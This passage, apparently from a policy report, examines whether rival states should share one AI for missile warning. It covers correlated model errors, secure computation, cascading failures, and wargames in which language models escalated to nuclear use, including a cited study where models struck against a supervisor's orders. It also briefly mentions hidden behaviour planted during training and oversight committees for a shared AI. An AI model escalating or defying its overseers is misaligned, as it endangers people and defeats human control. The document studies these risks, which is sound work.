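Supporters of a common AI can reply that separate national models may be less independent than they look. If B's model repeats A's false alarms, its agreement adds little evidence, as the earlier calculation with two warning systems showed. Researchers have found a large overlap in the errors that different language models make.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Mistakes were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had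 built them. If two rivals each built the best model they could, the two models might therefore make similar mistakes even if they shared no code.

Adding models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much independent information as two. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, which would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

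The overlap also depends on the subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 17 models all failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems in a mathematics test. On a graduate-level science test, at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of the 130 questions that all of them had attempted. These figures may therefore not apply to missile warning. Two countries' warning models would learn from different secret sensors, which might make their errors less alike, but both would also depend on simulated attacks, which might contain the same wrong assumptions.

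For two models, a formula connects accuracy, similarity and shared error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to calculate how often two models both accept the same false statement:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the rates at which each model accepts false statements, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, which is zero when the errors are unrelated. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of one model that errs 10 per cent of the time and another that errs 5 per cent. Both would err in 0.5 per cent of cases if their errors were unrelated, and in 5 per cent, the maximum, if the first model erred whenever the second did.

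They also measured the correlation among 15 openly available models by reading their internal signals. One of the two methods gave an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The table applies those averages to the same pair of error rates.

| Relation between the two models' errors | Both accept a false statement | Share of the better model's errors that the other exposes |
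|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.5% | 90% |
| Correlated as in different families (0.26) | 2.2% | 56% |
| Correlated as in the same family (0.36) | 2.9% | 43% |
| The better model never errs alone | 5% | None |

Two models from different families would both be wrong together more than four times as often as two models whose errors were independent. But each would be a useful check on the other, since the weaker model would expose over half of the better one's errors. If two governments consult the same AI, they get the same answer, and comparing their answers exposes no errors. The measurements therefore weaken the case for separate models but do not remove it.

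A foreign model does not necessarily give a good second opinion, though. In the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, models from different families shared errors on 8.9 per cent of false statements, compared with 9.8 per cent for models from the same family. With the second method, models from different families shared slightly more errors than those from the same family. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, and each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

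Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that works even when nobody knows the right answer. An operator asks a model whether 61 is larger than 72 and then, separately, whether it is smaller. A model that answers yes both times must be wrong once, and if two models both do so, they share an error. After correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check caught between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in their written answers. Officers could ask whether an object will land inside A and, separately, whether it will land outside. The check misses consistent errors, so a model that wrongly says the object will land inside A, and also says it will not land outside, passes.

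### Partial remedies

Joint training would address deliberate tampering most directly. Engineers from A and B would choose the data together, inspect the code and approve each update. They could compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, to confirm that both countries were running the same version. This would reveal a later substitution but not behaviour hidden during training. Each side would examine the other's data for signs of such behaviour, although the work of Clarke and colleagues gives reason to doubt that inspectors would always find them. The best training data would include real sensor recordings, which neither military wants to show the other.

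Machine-checked proofs can provide much stronger assurance about ordinary software. Engineers write down exactly what a program must do and prove mathematically that it does, and a second program checks every step of the proof. A and B could each run their own checker, so neither would have to trust the other's engineers. They might prove that the launch software never fires without a valid authorisation from both governments, or that it always stops when commanded.

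Such a proof would not show that the AI recognises missiles correctly, because nobody can specify exactly how a missile will look to every sensor in all conditions. The launch software could follow the agreed rules and still act on a wrong assessment. Proofs about software also usually assume that the hardware works, but a faulty chip caused the American false alarm of June 1980. Proofs are most useful for limiting what a model can do after it makes a mistake.

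The third remedy is to compute on data that neither side reveals. *New Approach to Privacy-Preserving Clinical Decision Support Systems for HIV Treatment* traces this technique, secure multi-party computation, to the 1980s and lists practical uses since 2008, including matching stock-market orders and auctioning radio frequencies. *Private Hospital Workflow Optimization via Secure k-Means Clustering* describes a common method in which the participants split their data into shares that reveal nothing individually, compute on the shares, and combine only the shares of the result.

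Suppose A and B each score how strongly their sensors indicate a missile, from 0 to 50. A's score is 40 and B's is 30. A splits 40 into two random-looking numbers, 7,312 and −7,272, keeps the first and sends B the second. B splits 30 into −4,115 and 4,145, keeps the first and sends A the second. A adds the number it kept to the one it received and gets 11,457. B does the same and gets −11,387. When they add these totals together, they get 70, the sum of the two scores.

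With only two participants, the total reveals B's score, because A can subtract its own 40 and learn that B's was 30. A and B would do better to reveal only whether the total exceeds an agreed level, such as 60. This takes a more complicated calculation, but A would then learn only that B's score was above 20. In principle, two states could run an entire warning model this way, using detailed data from both sides without either seeing the other's. That would answer much of the objection that sharing sensor data exposes the weaknesses of satellites and radars.

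Speed is one obstacle, because a warning model would have to finish within a minute or two. *Private Hospital Workflow Optimization* notes that efficiency has often been a bottleneck, although newer software has improved it. Dishonesty is a harder obstacle. *Secure distributed genome analysis for GWAS and sequence comparison computation* distinguishes two levels of security. The weaker one protects secrets from participants who follow the procedure but try to learn more than they should, and the stronger one also withstands participants who deviate from the procedure. Rivals would need the stronger one, but even that protects only the calculation. If B launches a missile and enters a score of zero, the result will be false because the input was false, even though the system computed it correctly.

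Combining all three remedies would leave each state fairly sure that both were running the same model, that the launch software obeyed the agreed rules, and that its own sensor data stayed secret. It would still have to trust that the model had no hidden behaviour and that the other side was supplying honest data, the two assumptions an attacker would most want to exploit. A government could reduce the danger by keeping its own sensors and model alongside the shared system, but it would then need a rule for what to do when the two systems gave different results.

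### Power in one place

A common AI could also concentrate power. Separate national AIs limit each other to some extent, since each government can use its own to examine what the others are doing. With one system, whoever controls the training, updates or data centres could gain influence over every member. In the slower ending of *AI 2027*, the American AI answers to a committee of ten to twenty technology executives and government officials, including the president. *AI 2027* suggests that such a committee might eventually give up its power to elected institutions or might keep it indefinitely.

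The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy replies that power will concentrate anyway. If countries compete, the governments and companies that hand the most work to AI will pull ahead, and they will have little reason to listen to citizens whose labour they no longer need. A deliberately designed institution could at least have limits. The plan is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a joint authority in 1952. A council of national ministers could constrain that authority on important decisions, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss it. The new organisation would have similar checks, and the states would keep their off-switches.

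The European example shows that recent enemies can pool an industry with military uses within about two years of the first proposal. But France and West Germany were no longer preparing to fight each other when they signed, whereas the United States, China and Russia aim nuclear weapons at one another or could quickly do so. Disputes over coal quotas could also wait for a meeting of ministers, while disputes over a shared defence system might need to be settled sooner.

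*AI 2027* suggests another check. Every committee member can read the records of everything anyone asks the AI, so no member can secretly use it against the others. Only the full committee can approve changes to the AI's rules. Two governments sharing an AI could adopt the same arrangement, which would protect each from the other's officials as long as people could understand the records. In the story, though, human researchers can no longer keep up with the AI by April 2028.

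These safeguards also conflict with what makes a treaty-keeping AI attractive. Consensus-1 reassures each government because the other cannot give it new orders. But if the treaty contains a mistake, or the AI has misunderstood it, the two governments cannot easily correct the error even when they agree. Off-switches allow corrections, but they also let a minority disable the system when it suits them. Requiring both governments to approve any change or shutdown would protect against one acting alone, but in an emergency, the government that first noticed a fault would have to persuade its rival before stopping the system.

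Kokotajlo and colleagues describe *AI 2027* as a forecast and recommend neither of its endings. Their recommendation came a year later in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay AI that far surpasses people until 2040. Kokotajlo discusses the plan in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Each country would regulate its own AI, without a single global regulator, and let the other verify that it was keeping to the deal. If the deal collapsed, each could shut down the other's AI. This is much closer to mutual recognition than to a common AI, although each country's systems would still be partly under its rival's control.

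## How linked automated defences can fail together

Two countries' automated defences can fail together in three ways. Each system may react to the other's reactions, so that a small disturbance grows. One system may depend on something that the other has stopped supplying. Or both may run the same faulty software and break down at the same moment, even though no signal passes between them. The first can happen between rivals that share nothing, while the other two mostly arise when rivals join their systems.

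### Each system reacts to the other

Suppose a fault makes state A launch ten patrol drones near its border with state B, and each state's defence software responds by launching a fixed multiple of the number of drones it detects. If both multiples are 0.8, B launches 8 drones and A responds with 6.4 on average, so one round of responses cuts the disturbance to 64 per cent of its original size. If both multiples are 1.2, B launches 12 drones and A responds with 14.4 on average, so each round multiplies the disturbance by 1.44. Each response is only a fifth larger than the one before it, but after ten rounds A is launching 383 drones, about 38 times as many as the fault launched.

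The general rule is:

xₙ = x₀ × (a × b)ⁿ

Here *x₀* is the original disturbance, *xₙ* is its size after *n* rounds, and *a* and *b* are the two sides' multiples. The disturbance grows if *a* × *b* is more than 1 and dies away if it is less.

| Rounds | Drones A sends if both multiples are 0.8 | If both are 1.2 | If A's is 1.5 and B's is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 9 |
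| 5 | 1.1 | 62 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 383 | 3.5 |

In the last column, B's restraint is enough to calm things down, even though A overreacts by half every time. But B has to accept having fewer drones in the air than A throughout.

The formula does not include speed, but speed determines how long people have to notice what is happening. Ten rounds last twenty hours if each answer takes an hour, but only two seconds if each takes a tenth of a second. Automation can therefore be dangerous even if the software reacts no more strongly than officers would. The spiral of alerts that Bracken described is the same loop with people responding instead of software.

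Real systems would not follow the formula for long, because they would run out of drones. They might also ignore small disturbances and react sharply to larger ones. Their multiples may be hard to know in advance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews simulated crises in which language models escalated suddenly. Joining could help if it let A tell B at once that the first launch was a mistake, because B would then have no reason to respond.

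### The crash of May 2010

Trading programs went through a loop of this kind on 6 May 2010. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) gives the findings of its joint investigation with another market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Prices were already volatile and buyers were becoming scarce when, at 2:32 in the afternoon, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

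Under that rule, if traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells about 900 in the next. This makes sense as long as heavy trading means plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. Each resale added to the volume, so the company's program could sell faster while the price was falling, in response to a disturbance it had helped to cause.

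The fall then spread. *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), describes how arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, moved to other markets and caused widespread disruption within minutes.

The E-mini stopped falling when the exchange's software halted trading in it for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, testified that the contract then rallied for the rest of the session, while the stock market, which had not paused, continued its steep decline. CME believes the pause helped the recovery. CME has an interest in defending its own mechanism, but the regulators' advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The committee added that five seconds might be too short after a big news event. A short pause can stop programs from reacting to each other's trades, but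 it can't do much when a price is falling for good reason.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law says high-frequency trading programs were the main cause of the crash. Chilton said there was "no one culprit" and pointed to the large sale, bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers. Chilton's account fits the drone example better. Each program followed a rule that seemed sensible on its own, and testing each one alone would probably not have revealed the danger.

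### One network depends on another

Failures can also spread when no system is reacting to anything. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) gives the example of a power station that fails and cuts off the computer servers it supplies. Other power stations need those servers, so they shut down too, and the blackout eventually covers more than half the system.

An earlier paper with the same title works out how much damage such a pair of networks can survive. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, imagine two networks of equal size, which could be power stations and control computers. Random links connect the stations to each other, and a different set of random links connects the computers. Each station also needs one particular computer, which in turn needs that station. A station or computer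 works only if its partner works and it still has a connection to the main cluster of its own network. The failure then unfolds in steps:

1. A fault destroys some of the stations at random, and their partner computers fail with them.
2. The lost links cut some of the surviving stations off from the main cluster. These stations fail, and so do their partners.
3. The computers' links follow a different pattern, so the losses now isolate other computers, whose partner stations fail in turn.
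4. The damage passes back and forth until it isolates nothing more or until no main cluster remains.

If each node (a station or computer) has *k* links on average, a single random network keeps a main cluster as long as more than 1 ÷ *k* of its nodes survive the original fault. For the two interdependent networks, Buldyrev and colleagues calculate a threshold of 2.4554 ÷ *k*. With four links per node, the survival threshold is 25 per cent for the single network and about 61 per cent for the pair.

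The next table applies their equations to networks with four links per node.

| Nodes that survive the original fault | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | None |
| 30% | 9% | None |

The pair looks only slightly weaker when the damage is light. But between 62 and 60 per cent, the pair loses everything, while the single network loses another two points. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, likewise describes isolated networks breaking up gradually and interdependent ones collapsing abruptly. Operators who had seen the pair cope with small faults might not realise how close it was to failing.

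A single network with a few large hubs, nodes with very many links, tends to survive random faults well. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that interdependent networks lose this advantage, because a hub in one network may rely on a node with hardly any links in the other and fail along with it. Missile-warning systems have hubs too, since many sensors report to a few command posts.

Two states would create this kind of dependence if each aimed its interceptors with data from the other's radars. Exchanging launch notices would not create it, because each state's sensors and weapons would work without them. The 61 per cent figure comes from a model of very large random networks in which every node needs exactly one partner and nobody has backups or repairs anything, so it does not forecast how a real defence system would fail. Engineers choose the connections in a warning system and can add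 spare ones, such as the direct sensor feeds that showed the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 to be false. The model does show the risk two states would take if they removed their backups because a partner's equipment seemed to make them unnecessary.

### Both run the same software

On 19 July 2024, a security program called Falcon caused millions of Windows computers around the world to crash. Falcon, made by the American company CrowdStrike, runs deep inside the operating system to detect signs of an attack. CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files describing new signs to detect.

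CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a feature added that February called for 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months because the tests and the first files accepted any value for the twenty-first piece, so Falcon never had to read it. One of the new instructions sent out on 19 July required a particular value for that piece. The software that checked new files before release treated all 21 pieces as present, so it approved the file. On customers' computers, Falcon then tried to read the missing piece, and Windows crashed.

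CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million devices, according to a Microsoft estimate cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, and many of them kept restarting and crashing again. They made up less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices but included computers at hospitals and airlines. About 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

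Each of these computers had its own copy of the same mistake (a common-mode failure). The fault did not spread from one machine to another, so disconnecting them from each other would not have protected them. CrowdStrike had also sent the file to everyone at once. It now sends new files to small groups first, checks for problems before sending them more widely, and lets customers decide when to install them.

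If two rival states relied on the same AI for missile warning, one bad update could blind both of them within the same hour. Neither would gain an advantage, but each state's officers would know only that their own system had failed, and might suspect the other state of disabling it as the first step in an attack. If the states had separate systems, a bad update to one would leave the other working, so that state could still see that nobody had launched anything.

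### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in complex ways, so small faults combine in patterns nobody foresaw. The parts are also tightly coupled, so failures spread before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

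Perrow also thought that such systems were almost impossible to manage well, because tight coupling requires everyone to follow a fixed drill immediately, while complexity requires people on the spot to improvise. A joint missile defence would face the same problem, and its officers, drawn from two rival armed forces, would need permission from both governments to depart from the drill.

*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that some accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems have ordinary causes. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, an American Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the Patriot's software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted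 anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

The CrowdStrike outage supports both views. The company blamed a "confluence" of a mismatch between two parts of its software, a gap in its tests and a missing check that the program was not reading past the end of its data. Each had been harmless by itself, as Perrow would expect. But such checks are routine, and releasing the file in stages would have limited the damage whatever the fault.

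If Perrow is right, rival states should keep the links between their defences few and loose. If most such accidents instead come from poor testing and maintenance, states could in principle make a joint system safe by testing and maintaining it properly. That could still be difficult. In the Patriot case, a single country had not installed a correction that its own specialists had already written, and two rivals would also have to agree that the correction was safe.

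### From flash crash to flash war

A "flash war", the military equivalent of the "flash crash" of May 2010, would be a conflict in which automated forces react to each other so quickly that the fighting grows before leaders can stop it. Defense One (2015), an American defence publication, used the phrase for the worst result of a malfunction across many autonomous weapons. The term's best-known advocate is Paul Scharre, a former soldier who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on such weapons. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) covers the dangers of using them.

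Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that regulators can halt trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly, but that battlefields have no such safeguard. He made the same point to Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025, saying that nobody can call a timeout in a war.

Financial markets do have people who can halt trading. The month after the flash crash of May 2010, the SEC approved a five-minute halt in any stock whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The rule applied to all American stock exchanges at once, so that one market would not pause while another kept falling. Some futures on share indexes also have limits at falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent, as Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains, and the stock and futures regulators can both suspend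 trading.

These trading halts work because every trade must go through an exchange whose rules traders have to accept. The exchange can stop all trading at once and even cancel trades made at absurd prices. Fighting between rival militaries looks harder to stop or undo because no equivalent body can halt both sides. Nobody can undo a missile strike, and a state that stops firing while its enemy continues may lose ships or territory that it cannot get back.

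In other ways it makes war look faster than it is. Scharre notes that missiles and aircraft take time to travel, so a missile exchange might last several hours. He expects warfare on land, at sea and in the air to outpace human control only in 30 or 40 years, if at all. Cyberattacks are the exception because they can unfold within minutes, and Russian ones have disabled Ukrainian systems in seconds. He also doubts that a collision between two drones would lead to full-scale war unless leaders were already looking for an excuse.

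Nobody has yet seen a flash war. Countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s, and Scharre mentions accidents such as those of 2003, when Patriot batteries hit friendly forces. None set off a spiral between two automated opponents. But militaries have seldom used the automatic modes in combat, and both sides in a conflict have hardly ever used them, so this record is only weak evidence that the danger is small.

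A flash war might not require autonomous weapons. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), wrote a fictional history in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange on 17 May 2024 and are unsure afterwards what caused it. Neither side in the story has deployed fully autonomous weapons. The scenario is plausible if leaders must decide at the speed of the software that informs them. It also suggests that a promise to keep humans in control of weapons would not be enough to prevent a flash war.

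### What pauses, limits and isolation would cost

Supporters of joining can argue that two rivals running a system together could build in the referee that is now missing. Their software could pause when events move too fast, limit how much force it uses without a person's approval, and disconnect one side's equipment when it fails. But all these safeguards would also restrain a state under real attack.

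The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty that would put a circuit breaker in every autonomous weapon and every AI system that advises commanders. An "escalation metric" would combine measures such as the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If it rose too quickly, the breakers would pause or scale back offensive operations on all sides. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening. The Center acknowledges that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying below the trigger, and that defenders might suffer short-term defeats. It suggests allowing defenders to respond in proportion, and accepts the remaining losses in order to keep a skirmish from becoming a war.

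That bargain might be acceptable in a border skirmish, but much less so in a missile attack. An intercontinental missile can travel about 2,000 kilometres during a five-minute pause, and its engines would burn out before interceptors in space could hit it. The treaty could exempt defensive fire, but in the hypothetical case of the falling rocket stage, A's defensive interceptors were what alarmed B. A five-second pause would delay the defence much less and might stop two programs from reacting to each other, but it would not give two governments time to talk.

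Each state would also need to know that the other's breaker worked. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under a Cold War treaty could distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside by measuring their neutron signals. No measurement of that kind shows how an AI system will behave. A joint system would make checking easier, because engineers from both countries could examine and test the pause software together. But the pause would cover only the weapons inside the joint system. B's own bombers and submarines could keep operating, just as the stock market kept falling in 2010 while trading in the E-mini was paused.

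A limit on the size of automatic responses would interfere less with defence against small attacks. In the drone example, suppose neither side's software may send more than 20 drones in one response without an officer's approval. With multiples of 1.2, A would reach the limit in the second round and B in the third, and both would stay there. Without the limit, A would reach 383 drones after ten rounds. But if B really attacked with 60 drones, A's software could send only 20 until an officer had assessed the situation and approved more. B would know this because it helped set the limit. A higher limit would protect A better but permit a larger accident.

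Competition would push the speed limit upwards. Scharre likes the idea of a speed limit on warfare but does not know how anyone could impose one. He quotes Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made worse but faster decisions. In a joint system, both governments would have to agree to raise the limit. This would slow the race inside the system, but each side could still continue it outside.

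Isolation is the most direct remedy for dependence. If A kept its own radars and power supply, its interceptors could still work after B's equipment failed. In Buldyrev's model, partly dependent networks have a threshold between those of a single network and a fully dependent pair. But A would have to pay for equipment that the partnership might have made unnecessary. Disconnecting during a crisis would be worse for A, because it would lose B's data when it most needed a second source, and B might take the disconnection as a sign that A was preparing to attack.

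*China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) proposes a channel between Washington and Beijing that could reduce this last danger. The two sides would use it only to establish whether an AI-related anomaly was real or faked, and confined to one place or spreading, leaving blame for later. They would quickly exchange a few agreed facts, such as when the anomaly occurred, what it affected, any signs of fakery and what they had done to contain it. A could use the channel to explain why it had disconnected, though B would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

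A remote command to pause or disconnect can also fail. Defense One warned that "kill switches" would work only if communications held and the software still controlled the weapons. An enemy would try to cut those communications, so A and B would have to decide beforehand what an interceptor does when it loses contact. If it stops firing, an attacker can disarm it by jamming the signal, but if it keeps firing, nobody can stop it after a malfunction that also breaks the link.

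To guard against a fault in shared software, the partners would need to install updates at different times, as CrowdStrike now does with its customers. If A installed each update a week before B, a bad one would blind only A, and B's system could still confirm that nobody was attacking. But A would have to agree to go first every time, or take turns with B. Some updates would also fix a weakness that an enemy could exploit, as the Patriot correction would have done. B's missile defence would then have that weakness for a week after A had fixed its own, and A would know about it.

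## What wargames show about AI in a crisis

Researchers use wargames because there has been no war between automated forces to study. In a wargame, players act as governments or commanders and make decisions in turns, and a referee or computer works out the consequences. Some of these games have been played by people and others by language models. The models often escalated, a few of them as far as all-out nuclear war, but how far they went depended heavily on the goals and options researchers gave them.

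### People in charge of automated forces

RAND, an American research institute, used a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) to explore how AI and autonomous weapons might change conventional conflicts. During the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also showed resolve by changing how much freedom their systems had to act. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals governments send each other, especially signals that a government wants to de-escalate. RAND calls the study exploratory, and one game can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

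*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a game about Taiwan that Stanford University's Hoover Institution staged in autumn 2025. Keating played it with China specialists and political staffers from both American parties. The players acted as senior Chinese generals advising Xi Jinping while American and Chinese ships crowded the waters around Taiwan. They had to decide whether to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region and fire at threats. The hub had never been in combat and had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. If that means one wrong identification in 20, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 identifications is about 64 per cent.

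Keating's group switched the hub on but required a human order before it could fire. Every other group also insisted on human approval, however dangerous the crisis became. The hub then malfunctioned, fired on an American ship and killed some of the people aboard. American politicians called for retaliation, and American ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy.

The malfunction was part of the game's script, so it isn't evidence of how often such systems fail. The players' choices are more informative. At least one group was willing to use an untested system in a crisis, but no group would let it fire by itself.

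The scenario is also a hard case for supporters of shared warning systems. Better data could have reassured state B about the falling rocket stage, but in this scenario Americans are dead, and proof of a software fault would not change that. Keating recalls that the accidental American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 caused a diplomatic crisis even though relations were comparatively friendly. Shared data might still persuade American leaders to choose a smaller response.

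The Hoover players used the autonomy setting to limit risk, while RAND's players used it partly to make a threat. Keating illustrates the threat with a paper by Michael Horowitz, which imagines President Kennedy programming a system to fire on any Soviet ship that tried to run the American blockade of Cuba in 1962. Soviet leaders might have doubted that Kennedy would give the order to fire, but the system would have fired without a further order. The threat works only if the rival knows about the setting and believes that nobody will change it, and software settings are hard to see from outside. Neither government could make such a threat alone with a jointly controlled system. That would remove one danger, but it would also give a government that relies on such threats a reason not to join.

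### Language models as national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The models could send messages and choose from a list of actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models of the time in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 runs.

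Each action in the wargame received a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. Even without a provoking incident, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. No model de-escalated significantly over the 14 turns in any scenario, and in some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 occasionally did. Nuclear strikes made up about 7 per cent of the actions taken by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

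All five models are now old. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a wargame between two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, with a model leading each side. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement, and the 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

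In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident built into the game made its choice more extreme. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

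Twelve of the games had a deadline, which affected GPT-5.2 more than the other models. The wins below exclude games between two copies of the same model.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

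GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, where it lost to both rivals, but it used them in every game that had one. Tests using only the open-ended games would have made it look much more restrained than it was. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Missile warning always involves a deadline too, but GPT-5.2's deadline was different because it limited the number of turns it had to win.

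Wargames show that using the same AI does not by itself prevent conflict between rivals. In every run of Rivera's experiment, the same model controlled all eight countries, and they still built up their armed forces. Payne's games between identical models ended differently. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game was over in seven. Each model played only one such game, and the scenarios differed. Each copy also had instructions to serve its own country, whereas a common AI would work for both governments, so the games do not test joint control.

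### How much the set-up matters

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was larger. A side with enough territory won the game. Every game had a winner, including those that reached all-out nuclear war. A model that made concessions would usually have lost territory, so the rules may explain the lack of concessions as much as the models' training does.

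In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. They expected nuclear war, but the models avoided it when left to set their own aims, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

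Two other analysts, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, had blamed the texts that models learn from, which contain far more reasoning about coercion and escalation than about restraint. League and Dawson suspect the goals instead. They admit that a few runs of each version cannot settle the matter. Their game also differed from Payne's because the models wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list. Both explanations could be right, since a competitive goal might bring out habits a model learned from its training texts.

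A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put single questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five steps, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Each model recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of its answers.

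GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and Payne's, where it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games. Part of the gap arises because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in each game. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of using them on each turn would do so at least once in 28 per cent of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged about that length. The rest presumably comes from the opponent, the rules and the deadlines.

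The models also gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and the five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

The models' advice also varied with the country asking for it. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy.

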